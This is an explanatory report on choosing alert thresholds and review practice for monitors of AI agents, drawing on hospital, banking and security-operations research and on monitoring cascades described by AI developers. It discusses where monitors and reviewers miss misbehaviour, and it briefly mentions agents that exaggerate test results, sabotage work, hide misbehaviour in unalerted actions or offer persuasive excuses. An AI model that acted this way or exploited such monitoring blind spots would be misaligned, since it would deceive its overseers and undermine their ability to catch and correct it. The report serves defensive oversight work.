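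When judges all miss the same kind of misbehaviour, their labels can fail to reveal it. Suppose again that 70 of the week's 100 misbehaving sessions are overt and 30 are covert. Three judges each catch 90% of the overt cases, with independent mistakes, and none of the covert ones. They never flag harmless sessions. A latent-class method would estimate that there are 70 misbehaving sessions and that each judge catches 90% of them, when there are actually 100 and each judge catches 63%. The wrong estimates fit the labels perfectly, so more labels from the same judges would only make the operator more confident in them.

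Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests are enough if researchers apply both to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. Each population provides three independent figures, which are the shares of people who test positive on both tests, on only the first and on only the second. The two populations together give six figures, enough to estimate six unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and two base rates). *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* covers this problem, which medical and veterinary researchers still face when no test is fully reliable. The method assumes that the tests make independent mistakes and that each test has the same error rates in both populations. Fiedler's biology results show how badly the second assumption can fail for language-model judges.

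Later models allow the judges' mistakes to be correlated, but this adds unknowns, so they need more judges or outside information. For AI monitors, the judges would ideally use different evidence. A judge that reads an agent's transcript and a program that checks the resulting files are less likely to miss the same sabotage than two language models that read the same transcript. Even then, the operator should treat the estimated error rates as optimistic until people have checked some of the sessions that every judge cleared.

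### Below-the-line testing in banks

Banks have a similar problem with software that looks for money laundering. They report suspicious customers to the authorities but rarely learn whether those customers were guilty, and they know even less about customers who raised no alert. Many therefore use below-the-line testing, in which staff investigate a sample of activity that scored just under the alert threshold. If enough of that activity warrants a report, the bank lowers the threshold.

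HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a review by Hong Kong's banking regulator, lists testing above and below the line among the common ways to set thresholds, and notes that no method is standard. Most of the banks it covered reviewed their systems every 12 to 24 months, and some also did so after a trigger such as a surge in alerts. One bank used a machine-learning model to dismiss low-risk alerts automatically, which added a second threshold. Staff audited it by checking a sample of the dismissed alerts and tracking the percentage that were wrongly dismissed.

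Testing is useless if nobody acts on the results, as happened at U.S. Bank. According to FinCEN (2018), the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, the bank capped the number of alerts its software could generate. It employed only 32 investigators even when it had more than $340 billion in assets, according to a Justice Department complaint. The law firm Steptoe reports that from 2007 to April 2012 staff tested activity below the alert limits and found a significant amount of suspicious activity. According to WealthBriefing, the bank then stopped the testing instead of removing the caps, and its parent company later agreed to forfeit $528 million. FinCEN said the caps had led the bank to overlook thousands of suspicious transactions.

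An AI operator with few reviewers will be tempted to set the threshold based on how many alerts those reviewers can handle. The operator can make audit results harder to ignore by deciding beforehand how many missed cases would justify a lower threshold or more reviewers. Some AI developers, including OpenAI, already sample activity that their monitors did not flag. In below-the-line testing, banks review transactions that score just below the alert threshold. A launderer whose transactions look entirely ordinary will score far below it, so this testing will miss them, as will any other audit concentrated near the threshold.

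### Deciding when to audit

FINRA's *Thresholding User Guide* describes a tool that automatically calculates when more labels are worth collecting. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, designed it for any process that produces alert scores. The user first assigns values to correct alerts, false alerts and misses. In one of the guide's examples, avoiding a miss matters 20 times as much as avoiding a false alert.

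The tool then switches between two modes. In one, it uses the best threshold found so far, and people investigate only what scores above it. In the other, which FINRA calls exploration, it sets the threshold to zero, so people label the next item whatever its score. The tool chooses the threshold using only labels from exploration, because labels collected only from items above a threshold are biased.

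The tool decides when to explore by estimating how much the most recent exploratory label improved the threshold and multiplying that gain by the number of items since then. It explores again once the product exceeds the cost of labelling another item. The calculation includes some randomness so that one label that changes nothing doesn't permanently stop exploration. In the guide's example, the chance of exploring falls from about 45% at the start to about 5% after 3,600 items, as new labels change the threshold less and less.

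This is sensible when bad items are fairly common. If one item in 10,000 is bad, labelling all 3,600 items would have only a 30% chance of finding any misbehaviour. The tool could easily settle on a threshold and cut back its exploration before finding a case. An operator could prevent this by setting a minimum share of sessions for random review, much as Pinterest's constant ε keeps low-scoring content in its samples.

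## How false alarms change the people who review them

Audits and confirmed alerts are only useful if reviewers recognise misbehaviour when they read it. The calculations so far have assumed that reviewers have the same error rates at every threshold, for example that they always miss 10% of real cases. In practice, those rates depend partly on what else is in the queue. In the example deployment, two in seven alerts are real at threshold C, compared with one in 112 at the lower threshold A. Research on doctors, baggage screeners and security analysts suggests that reviewers would miss a larger share of the real cases at A.

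### Overload and desensitisation

Alert fatigue is the decline in people's response to alerts as false or repeated ones accumulate. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations. The first is overload, where people get more alerts than they have time or attention to sort, so they miss useful ones. The second is desensitisation, where people respond less to an alert simply because they have seen it many times. Overloaded reviewers need fewer useless alerts, whereas desensitised reviewers might respond again if the alert were redesigned, even if they still got as many.

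The study used the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York, from January 2010 to June 2013. Their software showed them about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

The results mostly supported the overload explanation. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept any given reminder with each additional reminder per patient visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% with every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled in a year made no detectable difference.

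Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by following six newly introduced reminders. If repeated exposure makes people less responsive, acceptance should peak early and then fall. Only one reminder showed that pattern, and it was for flu vaccination in patients over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule desensitisation out. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study that supports it, where the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

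Low acceptance may also cause repeats, because a reminder that a clinician ignores can appear again at the next visit. The study was observational, so it can't separate this effect from any effect of repeats on acceptance. Even so, removing repeats takes little effort for an operator whose monitor flags the same harmless command every time an agent runs it.

### Why override rates do not measure fatigue

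Doctors override most of the alerts they get and go ahead with the order anyway. Ancker and colleagues cite override rates of 49% to 96% from earlier research. At two large US academic medical centres, the override rate for drug-allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013 (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, 2018). Doctors in a Seoul emergency department overrode 63.8% of 102,887 alerts (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, 2020).

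The most extreme and most recent figure comes from *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026). Staff at a hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

Many overrides are correct, so these figures overstate how often doctors wrongly ignore warnings. In the Alabama hospital, the prescribed drug exactly matched the recorded allergy in only 9.7% of alerts, and in 70% the patient had received that drug before. A doctor who knows that a patient has tolerated a drug has good reason to dismiss the warning.

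*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of doctors overriding alerts. Researchers who checked overrides against guidelines and patients' records judged 29.4% to 100% of them appropriate. The range was 63.4% to 100% for drug allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. The researchers in each study wrote their own criteria, so part of this spread probably comes from differences in how they judged the overrides rather than in what the doctors did.

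Changes in an override rate can be misleading too. Ancker and colleagues mention a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired its irrelevant drug alerts. Removing alerts that people nearly always override lowers the overall rate even if nobody pays more attention to the remaining alerts.

To measure fatigue, researchers have to look separately at the alerts that mattered. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, did this for 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse read the patients' records and decided whether each alert was relevant and whether the treating doctor had responded properly. They judged only 28 alerts (7.3%) relevant, close to the 6.5% precision of threshold B.

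The treating doctors responded properly to 92.4% of all alerts but to only 13 of the 28 relevant ones (46%). A doctor who ignored every alert would have been correct on about 93% of them. An operator who scores reviewers on overall accuracy could therefore give a high score to someone who dismisses every alert.

The 46% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 66%. Park and colleagues also chose alerts that doctors often override, and the three judges agreed only weakly on what counted as a proper response (kappa 0.28). The 46% is still a better guide to reviewer performance than any of the override rates, because it is the only estimate of recall on alerts worth acting on.

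### Unreliable alarms

Unlike studies of hospital records, experiments can control how often an alarm is right. Bliss and colleagues found that people tend to match their response rate to the alarm's reliability. If a quarter of alarms are real, they respond to about a quarter of all alarms. This is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell real alarms from false ones, because they would miss about three quarters of the real ones. Ancker and colleagues suggest that the same habit may explain some alert overrides in clinics.

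Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled studies of imperfect automated aids and concluded that an aid less than roughly 70% reliable is worse than none. This figure does not give operators a minimum precision for a monitor. At threshold B, the monitor classifies 99.9% of sessions correctly, but only 6.5% of its alerts are real, so whether it passes depends on which figure counts as reliability. The comparison with having no aid also assumes that people could do the job alone, which is impossible at a million sessions a week.

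### Rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even without alarms. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues that simulated baggage screening, searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too.

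Reviewers are affected by the share of real cases in their queue, which is the monitor's precision. The base rate in all traffic affects them only by changing that precision. Lowering the threshold from C to A reduces the share of real cases in the queue from 29% to 0.9%, although the agents behave exactly as before.

Psychologists describe such changes with two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person can tell targets from other items. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person wants before saying yes:

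d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ · [z(recall) + z(false positive rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A higher c means a stricter reviewer.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers wanted more evidence before reporting one, and this criterion became stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from other items, did not reliably change.

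A stricter criterion can look like an improvement. Reviewers who recognise 90% of real cases and wrongly confirm 5% of false alerts have a sensitivity (d′) of 2.9. If their sensitivity stays the same but they become strict enough to recognise only 70% of real cases, they wrongly confirm only 0.8% of false alerts. The table shows the effect on a week of alerts at threshold A.

| | Usual criterion | Stricter criterion |
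|---|---|---|
| Real alerts confirmed | 81 | 63 |
| Real alerts dismissed | 9 | 27 |
| False alerts confirmed | 500 | 82 |
| Share of confirmations that are real | 14% | 43% |

The operator sees fewer confirmations, and a larger share of them hold up, but reviewers dismiss three times as many real cases. Total mistakes fall from 509 to 109, so a reviewer who only wants to be right as often as possible has good reason to make this shift. The shift harms the operator if dismissing a real case is more than about 23 times as bad as confirming a false one.

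The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Caruso and colleagues found that smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, possibly because researchers had left weaker results unpublished. In most of the studies, targets made up between 2% and 5% of the items, and few studies went below 1%, where A's queue lies. Some misses may also be slips, when a person used to answering "no" presses that key too quickly. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, doubt that slips explain the effect in general.

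The rarity of each kind of target also matters. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches for illegal items in a game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If most of the real cases in an operator's queue are agents exaggerating their test results, reviewers may get good at spotting exaggeration and still miss the one case of sabotage. Raising the overall precision of the alerts would not solve that problem.

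### When the definition widens

People can also react to rarity by counting more things as targets. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and judged whether each was blue. After 200 dots, blue dots became rarer for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer or paid them to stay consistent.

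The last of the seven studies is the closest to transcript review. Participants read 240 research proposals and decided whether an ethics board should allow each one. When clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

If reviewers of AI transcripts do the same, they will begin confirming sessions they used to clear, and an operator could halve the amount of misbehaviour yet see little change in confirmed cases. A small change is enough at threshold A, where wrongly confirming 6% of false alerts instead of 5% adds about 100 false cases a week.

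Lyu, Levari, Wolfe and colleagues found that feedback explains much of the apparent contradiction between Levari's result and the baggage-screening experiments, where rarity made people stricter. They repeated the dot experiment with 51 people, reducing the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Participants became stricter when told after each answer whether it was right, and more lenient without feedback. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave a similar result, except that people who did the version with feedback first did not become more lenient in the later version without it.

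The proposed explanation is that people without feedback notice themselves saying "no" more often and suspect that they have become too strict, while people with feedback learn that most of their mistakes are false alarms and try to make fewer.

People seem to widen their definition of a target less consistently than they miss rare targets. Lyu and colleagues mention a study in which fingerprint examiners who got no feedback became neither stricter nor looser. Caruso and colleagues describe similar results for people looking for road hazards and for cancerous blood cells. Their pooled analysis also found that feedback after every item made the shift towards stricter judgements considerably larger, so experiments that give constant feedback may overstate how much people shift at work.

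Reviewers of AI transcripts probably hear about their false confirmations more often than their misses. When they confirm an alert, an investigator looks into it and may tell them they were wrong, but when they dismiss a real one, they usually never find out. This seems more likely to make them less willing to confirm alerts than more willing, but that is a guess, since Lyu and colleagues say the effects of incomplete feedback are unknown.

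### Security analysts and harmless true alerts

The closest existing job to reviewing AI transcripts is probably that of an analyst in a security operations centre, who investigates alarms about possible attacks on computer networks. Analysts can face far more alerts, though. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports on 115 million alerts collected from one centre over four years, or about 79,000 a day, compared with about 1,400 at threshold A.

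In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and 12 agreed that most detection systems produced an overwhelming number of alerts. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. In an earlier interview study, analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem.

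Part of the disagreement comes from the term "false positive". The analysts distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant had happened, from "benign triggers", where the tool had correctly detected what it was designed to detect but the activity was legitimate. For example, a rule that detects vulnerable versions of Java may be right every time, but many companies knowingly run old versions. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the supposed false positives were benign triggers.

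AI monitors produce both false alarms and benign triggers. A monitor that mistakes a routine file clean-up for sabotage has raised a false alarm. If it flags an agent for switching off a safety check, and the user had asked for that, the alert is a benign trigger. Raising the threshold can remove many false alarms but few benign triggers, which may get very high scores because the monitor has described the event correctly. To prevent benign triggers, the operator has to give the monitor more context, such as a record of what the user has permitted. Reviewers should therefore record whether each dismissed alert was a false alarm or a benign trigger.

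How well analysts do their job also depends on context. Analysts at one centre spent time investigating a surge of unusual network traffic that came from a new security tool. The networking team, who sat next to them, did not know about the tool either.

Analysts face pressures besides fatigue. Some at companies that monitor other firms' networks described passing on doubtful alarms to avoid looking incompetent or incurring fines. Alahmadi and colleagues also note that some centres judge analysts by how many cases they close, which encourages haste. An operator's rules can therefore push reviewers towards confirming too many or too few alarms, whatever the threshold.

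Ignoring a real alarm can do serious harm. In 2013, a security system that the US retailer Target had recently bought detected malware that attackers were using to steal customers' card data. Staff in Bangalore noticed the alarm and told a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Target's staff had also turned off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues say that most security operations centres avoid automatic responses because frequent false alarms have destroyed trust in them.

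Analysts can be fairly accurate when they do examine an alarm. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 employees of a security operations centre (SOC) reviewed real alarms from that centre. They judged 83% correctly but rarely gave a correct reason. Reviewers' written explanations may therefore be unreliable for improving a rubric or training another monitor, even when their verdicts are correct.

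### What the monitor and the reviewers catch together

Misbehaviour leads to a human response only if the monitor flags it and a reviewer then recognises it:

recall of the whole system = monitor's recall × reviewers' recall on flagged misbehaviour

Lowering the threshold raises the monitor's recall but may reduce the reviewers' recall. In the example deployment, moving from threshold B to threshold A raises the monitor's recall from 70% to 90%. The system as a whole catches more misbehaviour only if reviewers at A keep more than 70/90, or about 78%, of the recall they had at B.

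The next table shows how many of the week's 100 misbehaving sessions reviewers would confirm under three assumptions.

| | A (loose) | B (middle) | C (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 10,089 | 1,070 | 140 |
| Misbehaving sessions flagged | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| Confirmed, if reviewers always recognise 90% | 81 | 63 | 36 |
| Confirmed, if they recognise 70%, 82% and 90% | 63 | 57 | 36 |
| Confirmed, if they recognise 50%, 82% and 90% | 45 | 57 | 36 |

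The second assumption applies Wolfe's results to the share of real cases in each queue. Searchers found 70% of targets when 1% of images contained one, which is close to the share in A. Interpolating between that result and the one for 50% gives detection rates of about 82% for B and 90% for C. If rarity alone affects detection, reviewers still find more real cases with A than with B, but the difference falls from 18 cases to 6, and A produces 9,000 more alerts.

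The third assumption adds overload. At 15 minutes per alert, B's queue takes about 270 hours a week. Clearing A's queue in the same time would leave the team just over a minute and a half per alert. The 50% in the table is invented, though it is close to the 46% that Park and colleagues observed. At that rate, threshold A catches 12 fewer cases than B, because the rushed reviewers also overlook cases they would have confirmed at B. If reviewers recognise 82% of cases at B, A catches fewer than B whenever they recognise less than 64% at A.

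The team could instead keep spending 15 minutes on each alert, get through about a tenth of A's queue, and leave the rest unread. If reviewers took alerts in random order and recognised 70% of the real ones, they would confirm only about seven cases a week. If they started with the highest scores, they would read almost exactly the alerts that threshold B raises, so lowering the threshold would have gained nothing.

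The result is even worse under probability matching, where reviewers decide whether to open an alert before reading it and open a share equal to the queue's precision. They would open 0.9% of the alerts at A and find 0.8 real cases a week on average, compared with 4.6 at B and 11.4 at C, so they would find the most at the strictest threshold. Reviewers who read their alerts should do far better, but a team that has stopped opening most of them may not.

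These figures probably make the loose threshold look better than it is, because they are based on the assumption that reviewers recognise the extra cases as easily as the others. The 20 misbehaving sessions between A and B got lower suspicion scores from the monitor, and many may look less suspicious to reviewers too.

### Measuring and improving reviewers' recall

An operator can estimate reviewers' recall by adding sessions known to contain misbehaviour to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers confirm. If they confirm 40 of 50, their recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 90%. Planting all 50 in one week at B would raise the share of real cases from 6.5% to 10.7%, which might make reviewers more likely to confirm alerts. Planting five a week for ten weeks would keep the share at about 7%. The planted cases should be hard to recognise as staged and include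 the rarest and most serious kinds of misbehaviour. The operator can also add harmless sessions that reviewers cleared months earlier. If reviewers now confirm many of them, their definition of misbehaviour has probably widened.

There is less evidence that planted cases fix the problem. Lyu and colleagues suggest adding them to radiologists' work, with immediate feedback, but note that this increases the caseload. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

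Most other remedies have not helped. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe's group tried in the laboratory, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect if it only relaxed people's criterion for reporting a target. An AI operator could try an inexpensive version, a short practice session before each shift with many cases of real misbehaviour, but should check its effect on false confirmations as well as on recall.

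Falsely telling searchers that they have missed targets can also make them find more. Lyu and colleagues question whether this is ethical, and doubt that it would keep working once people learned the feedback was unreliable. Reviewers whose judgements become labels for the monitor need to trust what the operator tells them.

Removing useless alerts avoids these difficulties. Masud and colleagues estimate that the Alabama hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its drug-allergy alerts because the patient had already received the drug. An operator could similarly suppress alerts for a specific action that a reviewer has already cleared in the same project. But an agent, unlike an allergy, might learn to hide misbehaviour inside an action that no longer raises alerts, so the operator should still send a random share of the suppressed alerts to reviewers.

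### How far this applies to AI transcripts

None of the studies above observed people reviewing AI transcripts, and the hospital override rates are the least likely to apply to them. A prescribing doctor sees an alert in the middle of other work, dismisses it in seconds, and often knows something about the patient that the software doesn't. Someone reviewing transcripts does it as a main task and has minutes for each one, but may know only what the transcript contains. A reviewer's dismissal is therefore less likely than a doctor's to be careless, but also less likely to be based on better information.

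It is safer to assume that transcript reviewers will also shift towards a stricter criterion, because the shift appears with many kinds of image and in professionals as well as novices. The size of the shift could be quite different in transcript review. Searchers in those experiments look for a visible object, whereas a transcript reviewer has to follow and interpret a sequence of actions. More time per item may reduce misses, but the extra reading gives reviewers more chances to overlook a single altered line.

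Levari's ethics study is more relevant than the experiments with dots because its participants made moral judgements about written material. However, they only played the role of ethics reviewers and had no written rubric. Trained reviewers who apply detailed rules might drift less. The participants who were told and paid to stay consistent still drifted, so an operator shouldn't rely on instructions alone.

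An AI agent's transcript may contain a plausible excuse for what the agent did, and a reviewer who has just read a hundred honest explanations may be readier to believe the next one. Radiologists and baggage screeners don't face this problem, because tumours and forgotten pocket knives don't come with explanations. Network attackers do hide their activity, but security analysts mostly read logs, which rarely contain persuasive excuses. Existing research could therefore underestimate how much misbehaviour reviewers of AI agents will miss.

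## Using several layers of review with different thresholds

At threshold A, reviewers would read 112 alerts for each real case. An operator can shorten the queue and keep most of A's recall by using a cascade of two monitors. The first uses little compute, scores every session, and passes those above a low threshold to a second monitor that uses more compute. Reviewers read only the sessions that both monitors flag.

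Cost is the main reason not to run the better monitor on everything. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) mentions an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts, and says that using a second language model to judge agents' output is slow and prohibitively expensive. Goodfire has an interest in this claim because it sells a cheaper alternative, but few operators could afford to review every session at length.

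### Multiplying the error rates

Write r₁ and f₁ for the cheap monitor's recall and false positive rate, and r₂ and f₂ for the costly monitor's. If the two make independent errors, a flag from one says nothing about whether the other will flag the same harmless session, or the same misbehaving one. Then

combined recall = r₁ × r₂

combined false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

Suppose the cheap monitor in the example deployment runs at threshold A, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The expensive monitor catches 80% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. Together they have 72% recall and a 0.01% false positive rate, so people get 72 real alerts and about 100 false ones a week. The cheap monitor alone at threshold C produces as many false alerts but catches only 40 cases.

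The next table keeps the costly monitor the same and changes only the cheap monitor's threshold.

| Cheap monitor's threshold | Sessions the costly monitor reads | Real alerts for people | False alerts for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (loose) | 10,089 | 72 | 100 |
| B (middle) | 1,070 | 56 | 10 |
| C (strict) | 140 | 32 | 1 |

The costly monitor can remove the cheap monitor's false alerts but can't catch misbehaviour that the cheap monitor never flags, so the cheap monitor should have the lowest threshold that the budget for the costly one allows. Each extra layer also misses some cases. Four layers that each catch 90% of the misbehaviour they receive together catch only about 66%.

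### When layers make the same mistakes

Two monitors rarely make independent errors, because a harmless session that looks odd to one often looks odd to the other. Let ρ be the correlation between their verdicts on harmless sessions, which is 0 when the verdicts are independent. Then

combined false positive rate = f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

With both rates at 1%, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the combined rate from 0.01% to 0.109%, or from 100 false alerts a week to 1,090. The same correlation on misbehaving sessions slightly increases recall, from 72% to 73%, because the two monitors' misses overlap more. The operator gets 73 real alerts and 1,090 false ones, almost the same result as threshold B gives without a second monitor (70 and 1,000).

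The monitors that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini show how this can happen. Their chosen probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they used as a more expensive second monitor, wrongly flagged 0.3% and 14%. Suppose these cybersecurity questions make up 1% of harmless traffic, ordinary coding prompts make up the rest, and the two monitors' errors are independent within each kind of prompt. Multiplying the monitors' average false-alert rates predicts that both will flag 0.0033% of harmless prompts, but the true figure would be 0.0115%, about three and a half times as high. The cybersecurity questions would produce about four fifths of those false alerts.

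An operator can avoid the problem by measuring the second monitor on the sessions that the first one passes to it. Multiplying the two monitors' rates then gives the exact combined rates, whatever the correlation. In the example with a correlation of 0.1, f₂ would be 10.9% instead of 1%. The false positive rate f₂ is easy to measure this way, since threshold A supplies about 10,000 harmless sessions a week. The recall r₂ is harder, because measuring it requires confirmed misbehaviour that the first monitor flagged.

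Monitors that use different evidence should share fewer errors. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get weapons information out of a model. A probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the better classifier also caught more than combining the two classifiers. Goodfire reports that its probes catch reward hacking missed by language models that read an agent's reasoning. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who argues that a layer that misses many things is still worth adding if its errors are not correlated with the other layers' errors.

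A cascade can easily waste this advantage. If a probe detects cheating that leaves no sign in the transcript, a language model that reads only the transcript will probably clear the session. Anthropic's production system averages the two scores instead of letting the costly classifier overrule the probe:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are log-odds, so a positive number means harm is more likely than not. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 1.3, and the session can still trigger an alert.

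Alternatively, the operator could alert people whenever either monitor flags a session. If the two monitors in the example made independent errors, they would catch 98% of misbehaviour but raise almost 20,000 false alerts a week. This arrangement needs much stricter thresholds than a cascade, and the operator has to run the costly monitor on every session.

### Production cascades for harmful use

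The cascades that Anthropic and Google DeepMind described in January 2026 screen for users seeking help with weapons or cyberattacks. Neither covers agents that misbehave on their own, but both papers explain how the developers set their thresholds.

Before Anthropic's team used a probe, it built a cascade from a lightweight classifier and a compute-heavy one. To limit false alarms, the team set the compute-heavy classifier's threshold so that, used alone, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It set the lightweight classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its own testing, which limited misses.

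About 10% of traffic reached the costly classifier. If the cheap monitor costs c₁ per item, the costly one costs c₂, and a share e of items goes on to it, then

cost per item = c₁ + e × c₂

The first classifier in the cascade read all the traffic and used about a third as much compute per input as the second, which read only 10%. The cascade therefore used 1/3 + 0.1, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, and the first classifier accounted for 77% of that. A probe that uses almost no compute later replaced the first classifier, and this and other changes cut the total to an eighth.

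The cascade's effect on refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its 2025 system, but most of that fall came before the cascade. Their later version of the 2025 design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and a single classifier that read the prompt and answer together had a rate of 0.038%. The cascade of two classifiers had a rate of 0.036%, and its main benefit was that it needed less computation.

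The 0.05% comes from a month-long trial on live traffic and is a share of all requests, including any that deserved refusal. The false positive rate is therefore at most slightly above 0.05%, and may be lower.

The threshold in the trial also missed its target. The single classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat but refused only 0.038% of production traffic. Karne's thresholds, also set on WildChat, erred in the other direction, so an operator who sets thresholds on public chats can't assume that the error will be on the safe side.

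Kramár and colleagues did not fix a false positive rate in advance. They chose the probe's threshold to minimise a weighted error, which on the data used for that choice comes to

(50 × false positive rate on ordinary prompts + 5 × miss rate on attacks) / 55

A rise of one percentage point in the false positive rate was therefore worthwhile only if it cut the miss rate by at least ten percentage points. The team did not use harmless cybersecurity questions to choose the threshold. These questions count in the final test score, but with a weight of only 2, because the team considered occasional false alarms on them acceptable. The ordinary prompts used to set the threshold contained no coding, while those in the test were all about coding, so the probe's 0.7% false positive rate was measured on a kind of traffic it was not tuned on.

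In Google DeepMind's cascade, a probe classifies the clear cases and a language model, Flash, classifies the rest. Sending Flash about 8% of prompts gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Sending Flash more than the optimal share made the results worse, because it then overrode the probe in cases where the probe did better. A more expensive layer should therefore receive only the cases it handles better than the layer before it.

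Changing the language model can have a similar effect to moving a threshold. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were tested on short prompts with the same instructions and no adjustable threshold. Flash missed 8.6% of attacks and wrongly flagged 14% of the hard harmless questions, while Pro missed 16% and wrongly flagged 6.7%. An operator who replaces the model in one layer should measure the error rates again, even if the new model is more capable overall.

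### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described an internal system for monitoring its coding agents, which reviewed their sessions after the fact. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, about 1,000 of the tens of millions of sessions it covered in five months raised moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety and security teams, and none raised an alert at the highest level.

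If the total was 20 million sessions, the monitor gave 0.005% of them a moderate alert. That is stricter than threshold C, which flags 0.014%. It is also about 46 alerts a week, which would take less than 12 hours to review at 15 minutes each. But many of the alerts came from OpenAI staff testing the system, so the count is weak evidence of how often the agents misbehaved.

The absence of top-level alerts is also hard to interpret. OpenAI reserves that level for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming. If there were N such cases and the monitor gave each a probability r of a top-level alert, independently of the others, then

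chance of no top-level alerts = (1 − r)ᴺ

If r, the chance that a case triggers an alert, is 50%, five cases would produce at least one alert 97% of the time, so seeing no alerts would be good evidence that there were fewer than five cases. If r is 10%, it would take 29 cases to have a 95% chance of at least one alert. Nobody can measure r on real scheming without confirmed examples of it.

OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, along with others they had not reported. This is encouraging, but employees mostly report misbehaviour that is easy to see.

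By October 2026, OpenAI's system had activation probes below the model reviewer and two more layers above it, which the company calls an investigative agent and automated investigation. The top layer was a human response.

An investigating agent can do more than reread the transcript. For example, it could check whether another agent ever ran a file it claims to have tested. If the investigating agent gathers its own evidence, its errors are less likely to match those of the layers below. Even then, it may adopt the viewpoint of the agent it investigates, as METR's analysis agents did.

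OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. It also audits current internal traffic, which is necessary because the upper layers never receive a case that the lowest one clears. One way to audit is to send a random sample of unflagged sessions up the cascade. If the example operator did this with 5% of the sessions below threshold A, the costly monitor would process about 49,500 more sessions a week, nearly five times as many as the cheap monitor sends it. These sessions would include about one missed case every two weeks. If the monitors made independent errors, the costly one would also wrongly flag about 495 harmless sessions a week. Random forwarding is therefore useful for measuring misses, though it catches very few of them. The operator should keep its results separate from ordinary alerts, so that people can check them without overloading the main queue.

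### What recorded incidents can show

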